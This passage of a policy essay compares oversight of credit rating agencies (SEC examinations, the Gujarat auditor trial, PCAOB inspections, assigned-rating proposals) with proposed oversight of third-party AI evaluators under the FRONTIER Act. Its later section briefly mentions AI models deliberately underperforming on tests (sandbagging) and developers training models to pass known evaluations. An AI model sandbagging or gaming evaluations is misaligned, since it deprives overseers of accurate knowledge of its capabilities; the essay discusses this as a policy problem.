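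The SEC examined S&P every year in this period, but its examiners could not judge S&P's rating criteria. If the criteria were the source of the leniency, even a perfect examination could have missed it.

### Private ratings

Bias would be hardest to detect in private ratings, because outsiders cannot check them. The usual argument about reputation is also weaker for these ratings, because an insurer can hold less capital against a bond with a high private rating and so may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does.

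The insurance regulators' association, the NAIC, can supply the missing benchmark because its analysts can assess the same bonds. The gap in notches between their assessment and the private rating would be much better evidence than anything in the SEC's examination summaries. The main danger is selection bias, because under the procedure the NAIC adopted in 2024, its analysts challenge ratings that already look unreasonable.

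Suppose 900 of 1,000 private ratings are accurate and 100 are three notches too high, so the average error is 0.3 of a notch. If analysts review 100 ratings that look suspicious and 80 turn out to be inflated, they will report an average gap of 2.4 notches. That gap would be a good reason to challenge those 80 ratings, but it is eight times the average error across all 1,000.

An agency can also reply that it knows the borrower better because the client gave it confidential documents, or that insurance regulators are more cautious because their job is to guard against insolvency. These are reasonable objections to any single comparison, but they are less convincing if one agency's ratings are consistently further from the regulators' than another's on similar bonds, because the regulators' caution should affect both agencies equally.

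The wider checks that the NAIC began planning in November 2024 could eventually use defaults as well. Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025. If the expected default rate for borrowers with such ratings were 0.5% a year, about 16 of 3,200 would default each year. If the ratings were too high and the true rate were 1%, about 32 would. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large in an ordinary year, but a recession could, so the NAIC would have to compare agencies over the same years. It could do this with confidential data and publish only the totals.

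### Why no study isolates the effect of inspection

Annual examinations arrived together with many other changes. Dimitrov and colleagues list when each part of Dodd-Frank took effect, and the main dates show how little room there is to separate them:

| Date | Change in the United States |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Easier lawsuits against agencies, annual SEC examinations, power to suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities over inaccurate ratings |
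| October 2010 | Agencies lose their exemption from the rule against companies disclosing information selectively |
| September 2011 | SEC rules that remove references to ratings take effect |
| June 2012 | The Office of Credit Ratings opens |
| July 2012 | Most references to ratings in federal statutes are gone |
| January 2013 | National bank regulator's rules that remove references to ratings take effect |

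The economy was recovering for most of the period after the reforms, and the agencies had just suffered the worst damage to their reputations in a century. A researcher who finds that ratings changed after July 2010 cannot tell whether the reforms, the recovery or the reputational damage caused the change.

There is no good comparison group for measuring the effect of SEC examinations, because the SEC began examining every registered agency at once. Agencies that never registered are too small and unusual to stand in for Moody's or S&P. Europe does not offer an independent comparison either, because the same three agencies dominate both markets. When Jones and colleagues added Dodd-Frank to their model, ratings of European banks also appeared to fall slightly after July 2010, a year before ESMA took over.

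Bonds outside the US regime, like those Huang and colleagues used as a control group, can help show the overall effect of Dodd-Frank, but not the separate effects of its examinations and liability rules, because neither applied to those bonds.

Baghai and Becker avoided most of these difficulties by studying a shock that hit one agency, S&P, in one part of the market. They show that commercial pressure could still affect ratings while annual examinations were in force. But they cannot show whether the examinations reduced that effect, because the shock changed S&P's business and not its inspection, and we don't know how S&P would have behaved without examinations.

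### What could settle the question

The SEC could produce the best evidence itself by choosing at random which parts of the agencies receive especially thorough examinations. Each large agency has separate groups that rate commercial mortgages, banks, industrial companies and so on, and the SEC could draw lots among these groups every year. Researchers could then check whether the chosen groups became less generous to big clients, compared with other agencies rating the same securities. The laws and the economy would be the same for the chosen groups as for the rest.

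The samples would have to be large, but not impossibly so. If two agencies' ratings of the same security typically differ by about one notch, a study would need roughly 1,600 securities in each half of the experiment to have a good chance of detecting a change of 0.1 notches. It would need more in structured finance, because ratings of tranches from the same deal tend to move together. So many ratings are outstanding that the study would be more limited by the number of groups than by the number of securities.

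Such an experiment would measure the effect of a more thorough examination, which is smaller than the effect of having an inspector at all. The smaller effect is still more useful for the SEC to know, because it has to decide how many examiners to send and where.

Researchers would also need to know how much each issuer pays each agency. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, Indian regulators began in 2010 to require agencies to disclose whether they had other business with the issuers they rated, and some agencies voluntarily published the amounts. Baghai and Becker used these records to compare several agencies' ratings of the same debt. American agencies also earn money from other business. In 2015 Moody's earned $1.2 billion from it, compared with $2.3 billion from ratings. American agencies could tell the SEC in confidence how much each issuer pays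 them if they did not want their clients to see the figures.

Existing events offer weaker tests. Agencies come under SEC examination when they register, each on a different date, so researchers could compare an agency's ratings before and after registration with those of its rivals. But agencies choose when to register, and probably do so when they are about to expand. ESMA's fines have exact dates and named targets, so researchers could also check whether Fitch's ratings of its main clients changed relative to Moody's and S&P's after the 2019 decision. Such a study could easily miss a real effect, because there were only ten fines in twelve years and rivals read the same decisions and may respond to them too.

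## What theory and experiments say about inspecting paid checkers

Inspection makes it riskier for an agency to inflate a rating but leaves the reward in place. Economic models suggest that the reward is largest, and the fear of losing a good reputation is weakest, when markets are booming. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors became far more honest when researchers changed who chose and paid them and also rechecked their work. Studies of company auditors suggest that inspection can help even when clients still choose and pay their auditors. But the inspectors in those studies judge the audits, whereas the SEC is not allowed to judge ratings.

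### When inflating a rating pays

An agency that cared only about profit would inflate a rating whenever

*B* > *p* × *F* + *R*

Here *B* is the profit from the extra business that a generous rating brings, *p* is the probability that a regulator detects and punishes the inflated rating, *F* is the penalty, and *R* is the expected loss from a damaged reputation, which equals the chance that investors notice multiplied by the profit the agency would then lose.

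Suppose a generous rating wins a client worth $5 million in profit. The regulator has a 5% chance of catching the agency and would fine it $20 million, so the expected fine is $1 million. Investors have a 10% chance of noticing, which would cost the agency $30 million, so the expected loss from damage to its reputation is $3 million. Inflating the rating is profitable because it earns $5 million and costs $4 million on average. If better inspection raised the regulator's chance of catching the agency to 15%, the average cost would rise to $6 million and inflating the rating would lose money.

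All this assumes that the agency breaks a rule. If it instead publishes a lenient methodology and follows it, SEC examiners are not allowed to object, so the expected penalty is zero however thorough they are.

| How the agency inflates | Extra profit | Expected penalty | Expected loss of reputation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule, 5% chance of detection | $5m | $1m | $3m | $1m |
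| Breaks a rule, 15% chance of detection | $5m | $3m | $3m | −$1m |
| Uses a lenient methodology | $5m | $0 | $3m | $2m |
| Uses a lenient methodology, but cannot win business by it | $0 | $0 | $3m | −$3m |

With these numbers, stricter inspection of procedure would stop the rule-breaking but might move the inflation into the methodology. But investors can read a published methodology. If that raised their chance of noticing from 10% to more than about 17%, the lenient methodology would be unprofitable too.

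Before the crisis, agencies seem to have changed their criteria to win business. Senator Al Franken (2013) read the Senate an email in which a senior S&P official proposed a meeting about adjusting the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

Inspectors who check procedure mainly affect *p*, and only for inflation that breaks a rule. They could raise *R* by naming the agencies they criticise, which the SEC's annual reports do not do. They cannot change how much a satisfied client is worth to the agency, but they can reduce the influence of that value on analysts, for example by enforcing the rules that keep fees and sales targets out of their work.

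That last point matters because employees collect their bonuses in the year of the deal, while the firm may lose its reputation years later. Franken also quoted an S&P official who hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell. An agency might therefore inflate ratings even when this hurts its shareholders.

### What formal models add

The inequality does not explain why *B* and *R* change over time. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the 2009 draft, agencies inflate ratings more when there are more of these trusting investors, or when the expected damage to the agencies' reputation is smaller. Both are likely in a boom, when few borrowers default and an inflated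 rating can go unnoticed for years. Competition can make things worse in this model because it makes it easier for issuers to shop for favourable ratings.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested the agencies' argument about reputation in a formal model and found that it holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from something other than complex securities. An agency that mostly rates ordinary company bonds has a large, steady business to lose if its reputation suffers. Moody's had less of this protection by early 2007, when structured finance supplied more than half of its revenue. In the model, an agency that depends on complex securities is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough, because investors who trust it completely are slow to suspect it, and inflating can then be worth the damage to its reputation.

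Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, modelled fees, default rates and competition for analysts as varying over time, and found that ratings are least accurate in good times. In 2024, SEC staff looked closely at commercial property because it was already in trouble. The models suggest that inspectors who choose files by risk should look just as hard at whichever market is growing fastest and has had almost no defaults.

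Rating shopping can do harm even when investors understand it. In the model in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015), investors know that issuers may hide bad ratings and mark prices down accordingly. But they cannot tell which issuers are hiding something, so ratings carry less information and some money goes to the wrong projects. If investors knew which agencies had produced a rating, an issuer would have to publish them all, because investors would infer that any unpublished rating was bad. A rule that disclosed issuers' contacts with agencies could therefore reduce shopping without anyone having to judge a methodology.

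Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that concern for reputation keeps ratings sound, except for the distortion caused by letting buyers withhold them, and that regulators' reliance on ratings is a more likely source of trouble than the issuer-pays arrangement. This fits the evidence that Moody's standards fell after the SEC's 1975 rule. Models disagree about the effect of issuer payment partly because they make different assumptions about how quickly investors learn, and theory cannot determine which assumption is right.

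### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from outside finance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator.

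The system had safeguards. Audit teams needed set qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor for false reports. Even so, some auditors apparently did not take the readings at all. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

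The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233 in the end, for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
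- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' findings.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
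|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked dust and soot readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, while the rechecks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors mostly reported readings just under the limit, which were probably less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

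The new system changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, the researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the plant had not chosen the firm.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The drop was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

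This pattern probably arose because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit.

### Which of the changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. In terms of the inequality, random assignment and flat pay reduced *B*, rechecks raised *p*, and pay for accuracy added a small *F*. Together the changes worked very well, but the trial had too few plants to test each one separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

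Auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy only in the second year. The pollution they reported at the assigned plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus helped, but nobody randomised its timing, and more audit firms were also working under the new system by then. The evidence that rechecks helped on their own is weaker. After a recent recheck, auditors reported more accurately at plants still under the old system.

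The trial does not isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment, the parts most relevant to rating agencies. The researchers argued that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faces rechecks but still needs the client to rehire it can profit from being known as lenient. If nobody rechecks the work, an auditor can take the flat fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

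The old safeguards in Gujarat covered qualifications, workloads and certificates, much as an inspection of procedure would. They clearly did not keep auditors honest. But the regulator hardly reviewed the audits because it thought them so unreliable, which makes Gujarat a poor test of what a diligent inspector of procedure could achieve.

The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

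### Inspecting company auditors

Companies also choose and pay their auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors, so PCAOB inspections are a better test than the Gujarat experiment of what inspection alone can do.

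The PCAOB must also inspect foreign auditors of these companies, but some governments do not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares the auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Studies of rating agencies lack such a comparison group. The auditors open to inspection did better audits. They more often warned that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and allowed less manipulation of profits.

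Countries that keep American inspectors out may differ from the rest in other ways that affect audits. The extra warnings, like the extra speculative ratings after Dodd-Frank, may reflect only caution. The result on profits is harder to dismiss, because a large part of an auditor's job is restraining clients who want to make their accounts look better than they are.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB inspected. Audits of these companies improved after the first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff) relied on the same spillover, comparing similar companies outside the reach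 of American rules with matched ones. This spillover suggests that inspected auditors changed how they worked in general, rather than improving only the files that inspectors might open.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once the new regime applied, as one would expect if they trusted the figures more. The study relied on the regime reaching different companies and auditors at different times.

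These studies make it fairly likely that public inspection can improve the work of checkers paid by their clients. But none of them measures the true quality of an audit, and the inspections they cover go deeper than the SEC's examinations of rating agencies. PCAOB inspectors reopen selected audits and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. An SEC examiner who asked whether an agency had enough reason to assume a 5% default rate would come close to regulating the substance or methodology of ratings, which Congress barred the SEC from doing in 2006.

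### Could anyone recheck a rating?

Ratings are harder to check than the audits in Gujarat, where a college could tell within days whether an auditor had lied. A rating may take ten years to prove wrong, and even then a default does not show that the rating was unreasonable. Rechecking a rating means asking another analyst for an opinion, and that analyst may make the same mistakes as the first.

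A recheck could still reveal bias. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on CDO ratings at a single agency. The team that monitored existing deals judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that had rated them, and the size of the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same firm, so a recheck may work without a perfect benchmark if the people doing it have nothing to gain from the deal.

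*How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable* (De Bruyne, 2015) describes a proposal to build such rechecks into the system. The issuer would still choose an agency, but an independent board would send the analysis to two others. If either found it unreasonable, the board would lower the rating by one grade. However, the reviewers would be the agency's competitors. They might mark it down unfairly, or go easy on it because it will soon be reviewing their work.

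### Letting a board choose the agency

The proposal closest to the Gujarat trial came from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker in 2010. When an issuer of structured finance wanted an initial rating, a new board would pick the agency. Investors such as pension funds would hold most of the board's seats. The board would consider each agency's capacity and expertise and, over time, its record, so that accurate agencies would get more work. The issuer would still pay the agency, but the SEC would keep fees reasonable.

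The Senate passed the plan by a large majority, including 11 Republicans, but the final version of Dodd-Frank told the SEC to study it first. The study had to cover how to set and pay the fees, how to measure accuracy, whether the system would create moral hazard, and whether it would be constitutional. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system as it judged "necessary or appropriate", unless it found a better alternative. This made assignment the default but let the SEC put off the decision.

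The study appeared in December 2012. According to Franken, it set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option without choosing one. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff recommended more research. The SEC then held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013, with panels on assignment, unsolicited ratings and other ways to pay for ratings.

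An S&P representative objected that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. The securitisation industry's trade group, ASF (2013), warned of new conflicts of interest and moral hazard. Representative Scott Garrett, quoted in Carrier Management, called assigning an agency "a tacit endorsement" that would make investors rely on ratings even more. His worry is reasonable, since investors had trusted ratings too much before the crisis.

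On the other side, Hall (2013), speaking for the campaign group Better Markets in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall*, argued that Dodd-Frank's other reforms would not do enough about conflicts of interest. Jules Kroll, the head of KBRA, also supported a rotating assignment system, which would probably have brought his agency more work.

The main alternative under discussion looked weak. An SEC rule lets agencies that an arranger has not hired see the data behind a deal and publish their own ratings, which should expose any inflated rating. By the time of the study, the rule had led to only one or two such ratings. Agencies had little reason to work unpaid, and a harsh unsolicited rating was unlikely to win them the issuer's next deal.

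The SEC never formally rejected assigned ratings. It had no deadline, the industry was hostile, and hard design questions remained open. Interest elsewhere had already faded. GAO (2012) counted seven alternative ways to pay agencies, none of them in use. Some of their designers saw little point in continuing because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to adopt them. The SEC held more meetings on the subject in 2019 and 2020, but its list of studies includes nothing further on assigned ratings.

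The House Financial Services Committee's *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022), a discussion draft that did not become law, addressed some of the objections. It would have extended assignment to company debt, using a lottery or blind rotation and giving more work to agencies that performed well. Every assigned rating would have carried a notice that the government had not approved it. The board would also have considered the results of the SEC's annual examinations, so an agency could have lost business after a bad examination.

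Issuers could still have bought extra ratings under both plans. In the earlier example of three honest agencies, suppose a board assigns one at random and the issuer then publishes the higher of the other two ratings. The extra rating is about 0.4 of a notch too high on average, but the assigned one has no bias. Shopping would do much less harm as long as investors knew which rating the board had assigned.

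Assignment would not correct an honest error that all the agencies share. A board would also find it hard to reward accuracy, because it could wait a decade or more for the slump that exposed a lenient agency.

### Rotation and upfront fees

In 2011 the European Commission proposed that most issuers be required to change agencies regularly, but the version that became law in 2013 applies only to re-securitisations, which are securities backed by other securitised debt, like many CDOs. An agency may rate new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator for no more than four years. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before rating them again. Small agencies are exempt. The EU has largely banned new re-securitisations since 2019, so the rule now applies to very few new deals.

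Rotation reduces *B*, because an agency that must soon leave has less future business to protect. But the issuer still chooses the next agency and will favor those known to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors already faced a three-year limit and still reported false readings.

Changing when issuers pay leaves a similar gap. Bolton and colleagues recommended that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. In 2008 the three large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge upfront. This covers only the first recommendation, so an issuer that has paid three agencies in advance can still publish only the best rating and give its next deal to the agency that gave it.

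### The case for letting issuers pay

Michael Mandel (2020) of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that critics of the issuer-pays model overlook its transparency and the role of reputation. If subscribers paid instead, agencies would have to keep their ratings from everyone else, which would make the ratings harder for outside researchers to check.

Issuers also supply information to the agencies they pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) explains that agencies paid by subscribers do not get private data from issuers or interview them regularly, so they rely more on statistical models. Their independence from issuers therefore does not necessarily make their ratings more accurate.

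Subscribers may not pay enough to support many agencies either. Hamilton (2011) noted in *SEC report on credit rating agencies* that seven of the ten registered agencies were mainly issuer-paid and that two of the other three were moving that way. Public money is also hard to find. De Bruyne reports that a plan for a new European agency failed because its backers could not raise €300 million.

A conflict of interest can arise whoever pays for a rating, because investors have interests of their own. A fund that owns a bond does not want it downgraded, while a fund that has bet against it does. Insurers may want generous ratings too, and the client that would have pushed Egan-Jones over the SEC's 10% limit was an insurance company.

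The evidence against issuers is nevertheless more direct. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Even if the investor-paid agency was too harsh in general, that would not explain why the gap depended on the other agency's business.

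Most of these arguments support letting issuers pay for ratings but don't justify letting them choose the agency. Under the Franken plan, issuers would still have paid and could have shared their records, and everyone could still have seen the ratings. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, accepts that a board would create new conflicts but considers them less harmful than the existing one. A more serious drawback is that an agency with a guaranteed share of deals has little reason to improve its analysis until the board can tell which agencies deserve a larger share.

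## What the record implies for AI evaluators

Developers of the most advanced AI models decide which outsiders may test a model before its release, and they influence what the testers can see and publish. AI evaluators therefore have much the same reasons to please their clients as rating agencies do, but they face no equivalent of the SEC's annual examinations. Inspection is more promising for AI because another team can repeat many AI tests within days, whereas a rating can take ten years to prove wrong. The most important choice for lawmakers is whether to let inspectors repeat tests or confine them to checking procedure.

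### How outside evaluation works now

An AI evaluator might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such testing worked at the end of 2025. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers, and some of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, two leading evaluators. These organisations could benefit if audits became compulsory, so the paper's favourable view of audits calls for some caution. Its acknowledgement that evaluators depend on developers is more convincing.

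Evaluators get their money from philanthropy and payments from developers. They are small, with roughly 21–50 staff at METR and 15–20 at Apollo. The UK's government-funded AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Developers submit to outside evaluation voluntarily and choose which evaluators get access. Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few see much more. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic also says it is giving a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems.

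Developers and evaluators usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each evaluation. The developer can influence the evaluation's timing and scope, and whether the results are published. Developers publish "system cards" describing a new model's tests and risks, but some cards don't name the outside evaluators. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements.

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get to test the developer's next model, so even evaluators that take no money from developers have a reason to soften their conclusions. In the inequality from the previous section, access would count as part of *B*, the reward for pleasing the client, so changing who pays would remove only some of the pressure to do so.

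Oversight of AI evaluators is mostly voluntary. Eight organisations, including METR and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars fees that depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but rating agencies had a voluntary code too. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors. The new body would inspect evaluators and could withdraw their accreditation.

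### Proposals to license evaluators

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) objected that the law calls for a profession that does not exist. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over this proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

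The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version.

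To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Commerce could license it only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This departs sharply from the law on rating agencies, which bars the SEC from regulating their methodologies.

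LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill has sponsors from both parties and went to committee on July 23, 2026, and lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the department could never set standards for them.

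| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Licence, after Commerce approves the evaluator's methods | Registration, with evaluators certifying themselves |
| Pay and conflicts | Commerce sets rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding | Developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluator reports it within 72 hours | Evaluator reports it within 72 hours |
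| Who can stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Rating agencies competed for structured finance deals in much the same way. Registration with the SEC did not stop S&P from loosening its standards in 2011, so a licence by itself would not stop evaluators from competing this way. A licence would help mainly if Commerce used its power over methods.

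Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill as a translation of its published proposals, and said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not persuaded by it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws.

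### Closer to auditors or to rating agencies?

Published comparisons tend to be with company auditors. Brundage and colleagues also draw lessons from aviation, food safety and computer security, but call financial auditing perhaps the richest source of analogies. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also starts from accounting and argues that the FRONTIER Act lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events.

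An AI evaluator is much like an auditor when it checks a statement of fact, such as whether a developer installed a safeguard it had promised. Judging how much danger a model poses is less like auditing because it is a forecast, as a credit rating is, and two competent evaluators could reasonably disagree about it.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. Licensed evaluators would also judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate, taking into account how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be.

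AI evaluation also lacks the settled standards that auditors and even rating agencies have. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. An inspector would often have to judge whether a test was valid, as well as whether the evaluator had carried it out honestly.

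### An evaluator with four clients

AI evaluators have far fewer possible clients than rating agencies. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from four developers, which pay it $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. Each developer provides at least 10% of the evaluator's revenue, so under the SEC's 10% limit the evaluator could not work for any of them.

Dividing the work differently would not help, because an evaluator funded entirely by client fees needs at least 11 clients to keep each below 10% of its revenue. There may not be 11 developers large enough to fall under the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules. To keep its largest client, this evaluator would need total revenue of more than $40 million, including more than $30 million from other sources. If one donor gave all of that, the donor would supply three quarters of the evaluator's income and might own shares in an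 AI company.

Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. But even a higher limit, though meant to reduce clients' influence, could let any one client shut the evaluator down by leaving. Suppose the limit is 30% of the evaluator's revenue and the four developers each supply 25%. If one leaves and nobody replaces it, each of the other three will supply a third of the revenue, and the evaluator will have to stop working for all of them.

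A common fund would work better in such a small market. Developers would pay a levy into the fund, which would pay the evaluators, much as the Gujarat trial paid its auditors. One developer might still supply 40% of the money, but it could not withhold payment from an evaluator it disliked. Brundage and colleagues list levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one.

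### Who chooses, and what gets published

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give their evaluators timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. An evaluator could then write a harsh report without losing access halfway through the job. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and could hire a more lenient one next time.

Compulsory evaluation could make this worse. Moody's standards seem to have fallen after the SEC's 1975 rule guaranteed demand for its ratings. The FRONTIER Act would also guarantee demand for evaluators, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence if few other evaluators were available. If only two licensed evaluators could test for biological weapons risk, revoking one licence would leave the other evaluator with a monopoly.

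Selective publication could do as much damage as lenient testing. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of three evaluators independently has a 70% chance of finding it. About 66% of the time, at least one evaluator will miss the flaw, and a developer that may choose which report to publish can publish that one. If the developer has to publish all three, the flaw goes unreported less than 3% of the time.

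The FRONTIER Act would prevent a developer from hiding an official report, because the government would receive it too. A developer could still try out several evaluators informally and then hire the most lenient one for the official work. The developer would have to disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing each model, which might reveal some of these informal trials.

Outsiders can check claims about AI models more easily than they could check ratings of structured securities. Agencies almost never published unsolicited ratings of those securities, but anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale. If an evaluator claims that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, users may prove it wrong the same week. Users can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, or the version without safeguards that evaluators need to find out what a model could do at worst.

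### Methods that change quickly

An SEC examiner can compare a rating with the agency's published methodology, but AI evaluators have to keep some of their tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, much as arrangers tailored pools of loans to agencies' models before 2008. Unlike mortgage pools, some AI models may also deliberately perform badly on a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

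The public therefore can't check an evaluator's methods as well as it can check a rating agency's, and an inspector needs confidential access to the tests. The inspector also has to be quick, because developers keep updating their models and an evaluation can become misleading within days or weeks. The SEC has published its findings up to two years after a breach. If an AI inspector were that slow, its reports would mostly describe models no longer in use.

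The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by requiring a new report within seven days if an evaluator decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But this requirement relies on the evaluator to notice the change and admit that its conclusion is out of date, and an evaluator that wants to keep its client has a reason to delay both.

### How soon errors come to light

When a credit rating agency has issued thousands of similar ratings, a few years of defaults can show that it is too generous. Evaluations of catastrophic risk may never be tested this way, because AI evaluators assess far fewer models and the events they are trying to prevent are rare. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

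Suppose a good evaluator clears 60 models over five years, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The evaluator has about a 55% chance of finishing with a clean record. A worse evaluator, whose models each have a 2% chance, still has about a 30% chance. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of which evaluator is better, and gathering enough data to tell them apart would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

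This weakens one of the main arguments for the bill. Fathom, an organisation that supports it, wants competing evaluators who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" and lose their licences when their work proves unreliable. That could work for common failures, such as safeguards that users easily bypass. For catastrophes, Commerce would have to judge an evaluator mainly by its tests and reasoning.

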